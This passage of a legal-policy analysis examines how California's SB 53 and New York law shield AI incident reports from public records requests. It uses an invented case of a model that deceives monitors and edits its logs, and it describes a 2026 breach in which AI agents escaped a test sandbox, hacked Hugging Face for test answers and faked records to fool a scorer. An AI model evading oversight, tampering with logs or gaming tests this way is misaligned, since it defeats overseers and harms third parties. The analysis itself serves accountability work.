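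Secrecy could also make it easier for companies to avoid reporting incidents. If the reports were public, an employee or journalist who knew about an incident could notice that the company had never reported it. The exemption might produce more detailed reports but also make missing reports harder to notice. The vaccine example doesn't settle which effect is larger. The federal vaccine system keeps patients' identities out of its public data, so the low reporting rates suggest that neither a legal duty nor that kind of confidentiality is enough to ensure reporting.

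The candor argument for secrecy is stronger for information that companies volunteer, and fairly strong for internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. Large developers must follow safety frameworks, but they write those frameworks themselves. If publication made companies assess their internal models less carefully, the state would lose information it has few other ways to get.

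### What the ordinary exemptions would protect

Without the special clauses, Cal OES and the DFS office could still withhold sensitive information on ordinary grounds. The main ones are these:

| Concern | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Government Code § 7927.705, applying Evidence Code § 1060 | Public Officers Law § 87(2)(d), which also covers other commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury |
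| Investigations | Government Code § 7923.600 | Public Officers Law § 87(2)(e) |
| Information security | Government Code § 7929.210, for public agencies' systems only | Public Officers Law § 87(2)(i), including systems of organizations that have shared information with an agency |
| Danger to someone's life or safety | No general exemption, but the balancing test may apply | Public Officers Law § 87(2)(f) |
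| Personal privacy | Government Code § 7927.700 | Public Officers Law § 87(2)(b) |
| Other strong public interests in secrecy | Government Code § 7922.000, the balancing test | No equivalent |

In California, a company can't use trade-secret protection if secrecy would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Uribe v. Howie* (1971), a California appeals court held that a farmworker could see the pesticide-spraying reports that operators had to file with a county, despite a claim that the reports contained trade secrets. Someone injured by an AI system could make a similar argument for seeing a company's incident report.

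The states also treat finished investigations differently. California's exemption can continue after the case ends. New York's applies only to the extent that disclosure would cause one of several listed harms, such as interference with an investigation. In *Lesher v. Hynes* (2012), New York's Court of Appeals indicated that protection against interference ends when the investigation and any resulting court case are over.

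California's other exemptions leave a gap in information security. Section 7929.210 protects records that would expose weaknesses in a public agency's computer systems, but it doesn't mention private companies' systems. Section 7929.205 protects information about critical infrastructure, such as power and communications systems, that companies give Cal OES voluntarily, so a compulsory incident report would not qualify. Without the exemption for incident reports, Cal OES would probably have to rely on trade secrecy or the balancing test to withhold details of an unfixed flaw at an AI company. The official reason for the exemption is therefore strongest for technical details that an attacker could use, which make up a small part of some reports.

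### An invented report, item by item

In an invented example, Fernhill, a large frontier developer, discovers on 3 March 2027 that a model it uses internally has been deceiving the company's monitors. Two days later, Fernhill sends the same report to both states. Besides the company's name and the four required items, the report includes four details that Fernhill hopes will help officials.

If neither state had a special exemption and someone requested the report, the agencies would probably treat each item as the table shows. The table covers requests made while the flaw was still dangerous and requests made after every affected company had fixed it.

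| Contents of the report | Main argument for withholding | While the flaw remains | After all fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: Fernhill | Harm to the company's reputation | Release | Release |
| Date: 3 March 2027 | None | Release | Release |
| Why it qualifies: the model hid its actions from monitors and reached servers that held its own weights | Security | Release, perhaps without mentioning the servers | Release |
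| Short statement: for nine hours, the model edited its activity logs to hide its use of an administrator's password | Security | Release most of it | Release |
| Internal use: yes | Commercial secrecy | Release | Release |
| Exact commands the model used to edit the logs | Security | Withhold | Release |
| Supplier of the logging software, whose other customers have the same flaw | Security | Withhold | Release |
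| Training method that may have caused the behavior | Trade secret | Withhold | Withhold while it remains secret |
| Name of the engineer who found the problem | Privacy | Withhold | Withhold |

The public would get all or most of the first five items immediately. Fernhill's strongest objection would be that releasing them would damage its reputation, but neither state treats that alone as a ground for secrecy. The company might also object to revealing that it had used the model internally, but people already know that AI companies do this.

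The security details would be harder. Cal OES could argue under the balancing test that publishing the commands would endanger every customer of the software supplier, a specific harm that an engineer could support with evidence. In New York, the DFS office could cite the information-security exemption while Fernhill's own systems were vulnerable. If Fernhill fixed its systems before the supplier's other customers did, the office would have a weaker case, because those customers had not shared information with a state agency. The office could still withhold the commands if their release might endanger someone's life or safety, but a threat to ordinary business data might not be enough. New York's ordinary rules therefore also have a gap, but it is smaller than California's.

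Whether the training method could be withheld would depend on Fernhill's evidence that it was secret and commercially valuable. The engineer's name would be easy to remove and would add little to the public's understanding of the incident.

In California, an investigation by the attorney general would probably have little effect on public access to a report. Cal OES could not withhold an ordinary report just because another office had put a copy in an investigative file. In New York, the DFS office might delay releasing parts of the report if it could explain how disclosure would interfere with the investigation.

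Under the actual exemptions, both states could withhold any of the nine items, before and after the fixes. They would not have to identify a dangerous passage or explain why removing it would not be enough.

The comparison assumes Fernhill would write the same report under either rule. A company that expected the public to read its report might leave out the four optional details, including the commands that could help officials warn other companies. The public would then learn more under ordinary records law, but the state would learn less. This is the most persuasive argument for protecting voluntary details, but it is much weaker for the date, the short description and the other facts Fernhill had to provide.

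### The case for a blanket rule

Defenders of the exemptions can also argue that reviewing each report would be slow. In New York, after an agency gives notice that it is considering a company's request for trade-secret protection, the company has ten business days to justify the request, and the agency then has seven to decide. If the company loses, it has seven business days to appeal, and the agency has ten to rule on the appeal. The process can therefore take 34 business days, or almost seven weeks, and a lawsuit afterward could add months.

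This delay hurts the requester more than the company, because New York agencies must keep the disputed information confidential in the meantime. Reviewing reports takes officials' time, but few events qualify as critical safety incidents, so there should be few reports.

Uncertainty is a more serious objection to narrower rules. A New York developer must report an incident within 72 hours, before it can know how an official or judge will apply a records exemption. If the report might become public, the developer's lawyers would probably remove anything that wasn't required. Officials might also misjudge a technical detail and release something dangerous. Under a blanket exemption, the company's engineers can write more freely, and a state employee without their expertise doesn't have to decide what is safe to publish.

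But the states could have provided much of this certainty with a narrower clause that exempted specified kinds of information, such as unfixed vulnerabilities and trade secrets, and left the date and basic description open. Companies would then know before writing a report which parts the public could read. Disputes would still arise over borderline cases, and Cal OES or the DFS office would have to read a report before refusing to release part of it.

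## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the reporting system

SB 53's reporting rules had applied for just over six months when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal company test and hacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The breach made news around the world, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it to the state.

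### The breach

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach publicly, in a blog post on 16 July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on a combination of its own models, including one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

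According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's post, and connected it to the breach the next day. If the breach was a critical safety incident, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen around 4 August.

### The hearing on 10 August

Two California Assembly committees had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity when news of the breach broke. According to the machine-made transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, later testified, she asked him whether the reporting portal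 had received any reports.

Snow didn't give a number. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He had already told the committees that the state's knowledge of recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "come from voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation".

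He also didn't say which threshold he meant. He almost certainly meant that the breach wasn't serious enough, though his words could also mean that OpenAI was too small for the law to cover. Cal OES later told the news site Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

John Lindsay, who works on security engagement at OpenAI, testified at the hearing that he couldn't yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the breach because the investigation was unfinished. Snow therefore announced the state's view before OpenAI had committed to one.

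Nobody at the hearing mentioned the deception clause, the only part of the definition that could plausibly have applied. The committees' background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left it out, describing the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach didn't qualify under that description, but the actual definition makes the question harder.

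### Whether the deception clause applied

Arnold and Llerena worked through the definition in July, within days of OpenAI's announcement. They quickly ruled out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. A loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody died or was injured in the breach, so it was not reportable on that ground, even though people commonly describe it as a loss of control.

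That left the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divided it into three required elements and found some doubt about each.

**Deception of the developer.** The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but that is not necessarily deceptive. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have been deceiving OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information or, more innocently, might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

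Better evidence came on 26 August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had faked some entries, though only on a small scale.

This makes the case for deception much stronger but doesn't settle it. The agents were trying to fool the automated program that scored the test, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is not part of its "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that developers rely on the same records to find out what their agents have done, so an agent that falsifies them undermines monitoring whatever its motive.

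**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is probably too broad, because the clause excludes only deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably met because, as far as they knew, the test's designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could best respond that a test that rewards models for defeating security also encourages them to defeat the test's own security. But it would still have to explain how a hacking test was designed to elicit falsified records.

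**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They accepted that a model able to hack on its own could do more harm, but pointed out that most improvements in AI also increase the harm a model could do. OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model was a research prototype, which it shut down after the breach, and that its public products have safeguards the test lacked.

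There is a reasonable argument that the breach did meet the clause. The definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. The harm fell short of the definition's scale, but the clause requires only an increase in the risk of harm on that scale. OpenAI itself called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". However, the clause doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If the model was already this dangerous, the breach may have revealed a risk without increasing it.

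Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, mainly because of the third element, but the text doesn't require it. He also gave it in an answer at a hearing, not in a formal ruling. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, or a court could disagree.

The reporting deadline would have passed about three weeks before the public learned that the agents had falsified records, and Snow testified 16 days before the public learned. Arnold and Llerena raise a more basic objection, that the law makes a report depend on facts that often emerge only after an investigation, even though reporting is meant to produce those facts. OpenAI had the agents' records and could have looked for deception sooner, but Cal OES could not have checked the company's answer without seeing those records.

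### How the public learned what happened

Almost everything the public knows about the breach comes from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI invited. OpenAI updated its statement twice in July, gave a presentation at a security conference in early August, and then published its technical report.

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

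OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, although according to Mission Local it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators did not examine how the company had investigated the breach or what it planned to change. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators stated that the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

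Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their findings. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their experiments.

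Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but told Mission Local that it contained little about OpenAI's failures as an organization. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of those failures. The company conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

Even so, these voluntary accounts contain far more than SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the state.

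| Question | Required in a report to Cal OES? | Where the public found an answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the breach happen? | Yes | Both companies' statements |
| What happened, in brief? | Yes | Both companies' statements |
| Did it involve internal use of a model? | Yes | OpenAI's statement of 21 July |
| When did OpenAI notice? | No | OpenAI's technical report |
| How did the agents cooperate and falsify records? | No | Wijk and colleagues |
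| Should OpenAI have acted on earlier warnings? | No | OpenAI's own account; outside the investigators' scope |

Bauer-Kahan similarly said at the hearing that she expected OpenAI's promised account of the breach to be more useful to the state than anything it was likely to receive under SB 53.

But this depended on circumstances that may not recur. The agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and chose to announce it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to report the incident.

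Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the committees that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted her company to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, and published the cases on 30 July. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that review unless officials had passed on a warning.

More incidents came to light over the following months, and companies did not disclose all of them. Meta disclosed unauthorized actions by its agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed further cases. Mission Local noted that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other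 cases from press reports, including an agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and a model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### The attorney general's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand documents that Cal OES cannot. He announced a formal investigation of the breach and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

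On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The press release on the case, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the state alleges deception and a public nuisance, and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Neither claim depends on whether the breach was a critical safety incident.

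Bonta called the breach one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

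OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

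If Bonta is right, the state did not get a full account even with a subpoena, so a report with four required items would have been unlikely to provide one. The public could still learn more from the lawsuit than it has from the reporting system. The Public Records Act does not apply to California's courts, which presume that documents filed in a civil case are open unless a judge makes findings that justify sealing them. So if one side filed an incident report as evidence, SB 53's exemption would not by itself keep it secret.

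### What the exemption did and didn't hide

The exemption is not known to have hidden a report about the Hugging Face breach. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident kept the breach out of the reporting system, and the state's position is that no report was required. If OpenAI had filed one, the public would have had no right to see it. KQED pointed out in July that reporting an incident to the state does not make it public.

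Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the breach. If he is right, the public might have been able to get a report on it, because that bill did not exempt incident reports from public records requests.

Snow never said how many reports the portal had received, so OpenAI may have filed one as a precaution. If it did, his testimony would make the report harder to withhold, because a requester could quote him to argue that the breach was not a critical safety incident and that the exemption for reports of such incidents therefore didn't apply. Cal OES could still rely on the exemption for complaints.

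Other records about the breach may be easier to get. Snow testified that Cal OES was exchanging information with OpenAI and Anthropic and had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53. Emails and briefing slides from those contacts are not incident reports, so Cal OES would need a different reason to withhold them. Its best argument would probably be that the companies were volunteering the information and would be less candid if it were made public.

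The exemption is more likely to have hidden an internal-use risk summary. The model most responsible for the breach existed only inside OpenAI, and the company said in July that it would review the incident under its framework for managing severe risks. If that review included an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, OpenAI had to send Cal OES a summary. The public has no right to see any such summary and cannot tell whether it mentions Hugging Face.

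Cal OES's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, may not mention the breach either. The summary only has to cover critical safety incidents, so if Cal OES keeps to Snow's view, it could accurately report that there were none in 2026.

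## Objections about accountability, and proposals for more disclosure

Since the Hugging Face breach, most critics of SB 53 have complained that companies have to report too few incidents. Critics often confuse this with a separate problem raised by the exemption, which is who may read a report once the state has it.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the web page for a bill she introduced on 7 December, that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that "as a result" much of what people know about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary accounts. The threshold is only part of the explanation. Even if the breach had clearly qualified, OpenAI would have sent the state a short report that the public had no right to read, and people would still have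 depended on the company's account.

The table shows what would happen after a similar breach if Cal OES still held that such a breach falls below the current threshold.

| | Reports stay exempt | Public can request redacted reports |
|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | The state gets no report | The state gets no report, so there is nothing to request |
| Threshold lowered to cover the breach | The state gets a report that the public can't request | The state gets a report, and the public can read most of it |

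Lowering the threshold without changing the exemption could reduce public access. A requester can now argue that a precautionary report of a minor event is not exempt, but would lose that argument if lawmakers expanded the definition to include the event.

### Whether companies are complying

The best-known version of the accountability objection is Bauer-Kahan's remark in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. People can check for themselves whether a company has met some of its duties, such as posting a safety framework, but not whether it has sent the state an incident report or an internal-use summary.

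Suppose a company that trains large AI models has never mentioned filing an incident report. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The company is not a frontier developer, so it has no duty to report.
- It has had no incidents.
- It has had incidents, but none met the threshold.
- It filed a report, which is exempt.
- It broke the law by failing to report.

The exemption hides only reports that companies have filed, but outsiders then have trouble telling a company that reported an incident from one that broke the law by not reporting it.

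It can also be hard to tell whether a company is a frontier developer. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. New York will publish a list of large developers, but California doesn't publish a list of covered companies. Bauer-Kahan herself said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed, according to Mission Local. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that companies are breaking the law.

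Someone who suspects a violation can complain to the attorney general, but can't sue for the penalty. If the attorney general does nothing, the person may never learn whether the complaint was mistaken or the office was too busy to pursue it.

The best reply to this objection is that employees can see what the public can't. LawAI points out that California law protects any employee, not just safety staff, who has reasonable cause to believe that a company has failed to report an incident and tells the authorities. LawAI also suggests that this protection gives a company a reason to tell its staff when it has reported an imminent danger, because otherwise employees might report the company unnecessarily.

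This check depends on an employee knowing both that an incident happened and that the company didn't report it. An engineer might see a model deceive its monitors without learning whether the company reported it. The fines for retaliation are also small. They are capped at $10,000 for each violation of the state's whistleblower protections, which is 1 percent of the maximum fine for breaking SB 53's other rules. LawAI notes that an employee's own lawsuit for damages could deter a company more.

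The attorney general can also investigate on his own initiative, as Rob Bonta did after the breach. But his lawsuit against OpenAI does not depend on SB 53's reporting duty, so it may never establish whether the company met that duty.

### Whether the state office acts on reports

Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack doesn't specify how quickly or thoroughly. The office doesn't have to reply to the developer or publish its conclusions about a particular incident, so people outside government can't easily tell whether an expert studied a report or the office only filed it.

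LawAI raises the more serious concern that Cal OES may be unable to do much with a report, even after reading it carefully. The office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. Making reports public wouldn't give either office more power, but it could show voters and legislators that an office had known about a danger and lacked the means to respond.

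Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law makes the government responsible for checking companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, makes the fullest case for this approach. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and on officials to verify what the companies tell them. If officials do this well, the public can benefit from incident reports without reading them.

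Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider how to sort that information one of the state's important early choices. Both points concern what officials know and how they use it, and neither would by itself let the public judge whether officials were doing their job.

The Carnegie report also illustrates how small this field is. One member of its writing group now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. All three contributed before changing jobs, and such expertise is useful to a new regulator. But if officials and companies hire from the same small group of experts, it helps to have someone outside that group check their work.

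The Legislature is an obvious candidate for oversight. Its main review of SB 53 so far was a hearing on 27 October 2026 under Outcomes Review, a program in which Assembly members examine whether laws are working as intended. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas' *Speaker Rivas Expands First-in-Nation Outcomes Review Oversight Program, Releases Inaugural Annual Report* (2026) lists Bauer-Kahan's hearing as the first in the 2027 group of reviews. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a background paper and a video recording of the hearing on its website, so the public can follow at least this part of the oversight.

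Lawmakers questioned company executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents, according to Leathley (2026), *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills for the next session and said it wasn't acceptable to release the models and "then accept the consequences".

Legislators can hold such a hearing without reading any incident reports, but they need to know at least how many Cal OES has received to judge how it handles them. Bauer-Kahan got no number when she asked in August.

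Staffing records, budgets and contracts with outside specialists are not incident reports, so journalists could still use them despite the exemption to investigate whether Cal OES has the technical expertise that LawAI says it needs. These records would not show how the agency handled a particular case.

### What injured people and researchers lose

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. His company had detected the attack on its own systems. Other victims may not be able to detect such attacks, and people who are physically injured may be even less likely to learn what an AI model did.

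Suppose an AI agent takes control of equipment in a warehouse and injures a worker. The developer tells Cal OES that its model evaded control. The worker knows only that a machine moved unexpectedly, and sues the equipment's manufacturer. The worker would have learned from the developer's report which other company to investigate, but SB 53 gives the worker no right to read it.

The usual reply is that the worker can still get the report through discovery, but the worker has to suspect the developer first. California normally allows two years to sue over a personal injury. The period can start later if the injured person had no reason to suspect the cause, but arguing about the start date makes a case slower and more expensive.

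SB 53 offers injured people little other help. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, reported before the bill became law that it would not make suing AI companies easier and would only punish those that hid information. That criticism concerns the law's lack of a private right to sue. Public access to reports would not create one, but it would help people use the rights they already have under ordinary injury law.

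Researchers lose evidence of how many serious incidents occur. They can learn a great deal from a detailed account of one incident, as they did from the outside investigation of the breach. But companies choose which incidents to describe publicly, so if they publish three accounts in a year, researchers can't tell whether those were the only serious incidents or three out of 30. Without the total, researchers can't estimate how common such failures are or whether safeguards are reducing them.

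Defenders of the exemption could answer that the state will receive too few reports for useful statistics, and that the reports will contain too little information about causes. This is fair for reports with only the four required items. Even a short report would help show whether the published cases were typical, but the narrow reporting threshold would still keep most near misses out of the state's files.

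Outside testers also can't easily fill the gap. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect companies that evaluate AI models from retaliation for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation. An evaluator that went to the authorities could lose its contract and its access to the model.

### Whether employees' warnings go any further

The exemption for employee reports helps protect the people who write them. But an employee could warn the attorney general of a serious danger, and nobody outside government would have a right to know.

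This matters most when the danger involves no violation of law because, as LawAI points out, the attorney general's mandate is limited. If an employee reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company has followed its framework and broken no law, the attorney general may have no obvious next step. The company could then release the model without the attorney general acting on the warning.

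SB 53 also requires a large developer to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update the employee every month, and inform its board every quarter. LawAI considers the board updates especially important. Through them, a warning should reach people who can stop a project even if the state does nothing. But those people also have a financial interest in the project, so they are not a substitute for an independent official.

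Press criticism of the whistleblower rules has focused on who gets protection. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. His earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the whole law. Publishing employee reports would not address either complaint, and could make some employees more afraid to report.

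Under SB 53, whether someone is a "covered employee" affects both their protection from retaliation and whether their report is exempt from disclosure. LawAI explains that the term could include most people who work on information security, or only the few who deal directly with catastrophic risk. Suppose a security engineer warns the attorney general about a danger that doesn't involve a violation of law. SB 53 protects her from retaliation and exempts her report only on the broad reading. A journalist requesting the report would therefore want a court to adopt the narrow reading, which would leave the engineer without SB 53's protection.

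One option would avoid this conflict by letting the attorney general publish an employee's report only if the employee consented. An employee who had left the industry might welcome that. The office would still need to check whether the report identified colleagues, and whether the company or a reporter had pressured the employee to agree.

### Selective release

If Cal OES can choose whether to release an incident report, it could publish the reports that make the state look effective and withhold the rest. No one appears to have accused it of doing this, but Cal OES is part of the governor's office, and Governor Gavin Newsom has a reason to want SB 53 to look successful. When critics said in September that he should not have vetoed SB 1047, his spokesperson defended him by pointing to SB 53, Mission Local reported.

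A Cal OES official testified in August that the OpenAI breach fell below SB 53's threshold, without disclosing the information needed to check that conclusion. He was answering questions at a public hearing, so this doesn't suggest bad faith, but it shows that the office can influence how people see a case while releasing almost none of the evidence.

Defenders can reply that discretion is better than a ban on release because it lets officials warn people about a continuing danger. They can also cite California's rule against selective disclosure, but each incident report is a separate record, so releasing a reassuring report about one company wouldn't require Cal OES to release an embarrassing one about another.

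A written release policy would reduce the problem. For example, Cal OES could commit to publishing a description of any incident that killed someone, unless officials identified a specific danger. New York's DFS office could do the same, since its exemption leaves it similar discretion. Such a policy would be easier to change than a law, but the public could see when an office departed from it.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

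On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law the year before and was, according to The Next Web, the first major AI company to ask for changes to it.

The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, when developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining a potential serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

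None of these changes, as The Next Web describes them, would give the public access to incident reports. They were mainly meant to prevent and detect the kind of attack that had just happened. If lawmakers had also made such attacks reportable to Cal OES without changing the exemption, the public would still have had no right to the reports.

OpenAI's definition would cover an attack on another company such as Hugging Face. It might not cover a model that deceived its developer but stayed inside the developer's network, because no third party's information would be at risk. That would leave out some of the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover.

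Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous before its release, but found the company's claims of past support for SB 53 "a little funny". An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. This suspicion fits costly monitoring rules better than it fits disclosure, because publishing short incident reports would cost a small company little, and OpenAI would probably have more incidents to publish than most companies.

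### The ASSURE Act and outside auditors

Bauer-Kahan's new bill, Assembly Bill 1, goes much further than OpenAI's request. She says it would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the losses of control that companies disclosed last summer. Developers would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at immediate risk. The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers.

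The bill would also apply to more companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that it lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue, so well-funded companies with few sales would no longer escape the fines.

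Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and reports that Attorney General Bonta is formally co-sponsoring it. Bonta enforces SB 53, so his support suggests he considers the current law too weak. According to Mowshowitz, the bill follows recommendations that the Newsom administration published in November. Newsom leaves office in January, so a different governor will decide whether to sign it.

Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't mention the records exemption. If the exemption stays as it is, Cal OES would receive more reports, and receive them faster, but the public would have no right to read them. The bill's main new route to disclosure is an emergency order, which Cal OES could use to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about it. Such orders would help in a crisis, but officials would decide when to issue them, so the concern about selective release would remain.

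California has also enacted laws that create a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In principle, an auditor could check whether a company had reported its incidents, and the reports could stay unpublished. Illinois's SB 315 relies more heavily on such audits, and will require large developers to have them done independently every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so for now the states decide how much the public can see of the reports they collect.

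### What each kind of disclosure would reveal

Lawmakers could give people more information without releasing every report in full. The options differ in who would get the information and what could go wrong.

| Option | What it would reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the number of reports | Whether companies are using the reporting system | Readers may misinterpret a low number |
| Release redacted reports | Which company had an incident, when, and what happened in brief | Officials may miss a sensitive detail |
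| Release reports after a delay | Most of the report, once the danger has passed | The information may arrive too late to help |
| Require referral to legislators | The full report, but only to selected legislators | Someone may leak it |
| Notify affected parties | What happened to the person or company harmed | The developer may not know whom it harmed |

Publishing the number of reports would be the easiest change, and Cal OES could probably make it without a new law. Bauer-Kahan asked for little more than this in August. The number would be most useful if the office also published how many reports it had reviewed and how many it had decided were not critical safety incidents. If it announced only that it had received no reports, people still couldn't tell whether companies had been safe, had ignored the law, or had correctly decided that nothing met the threshold.

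Cal OES could also publish the dates on which each large developer sent its internal-use summaries. Because these summaries are routine, unlike incident reports, a list of filing dates would show which companies were keeping to their schedules without suggesting that any had had an incident. An empty entry would need an explanation, because the company might have made no new assessment in that period. Of all the options, this one would do the most to reduce doubts about compliance at the least risk to security.

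The public would learn much more from redacted reports. Lawmakers could apply the redaction rules for safety frameworks to SB 53's incident reports, but no prominent proposal appears to do so. Companies would have less reason to write short reports if the law guaranteed that technical details about an unfixed flaw would stay confidential.

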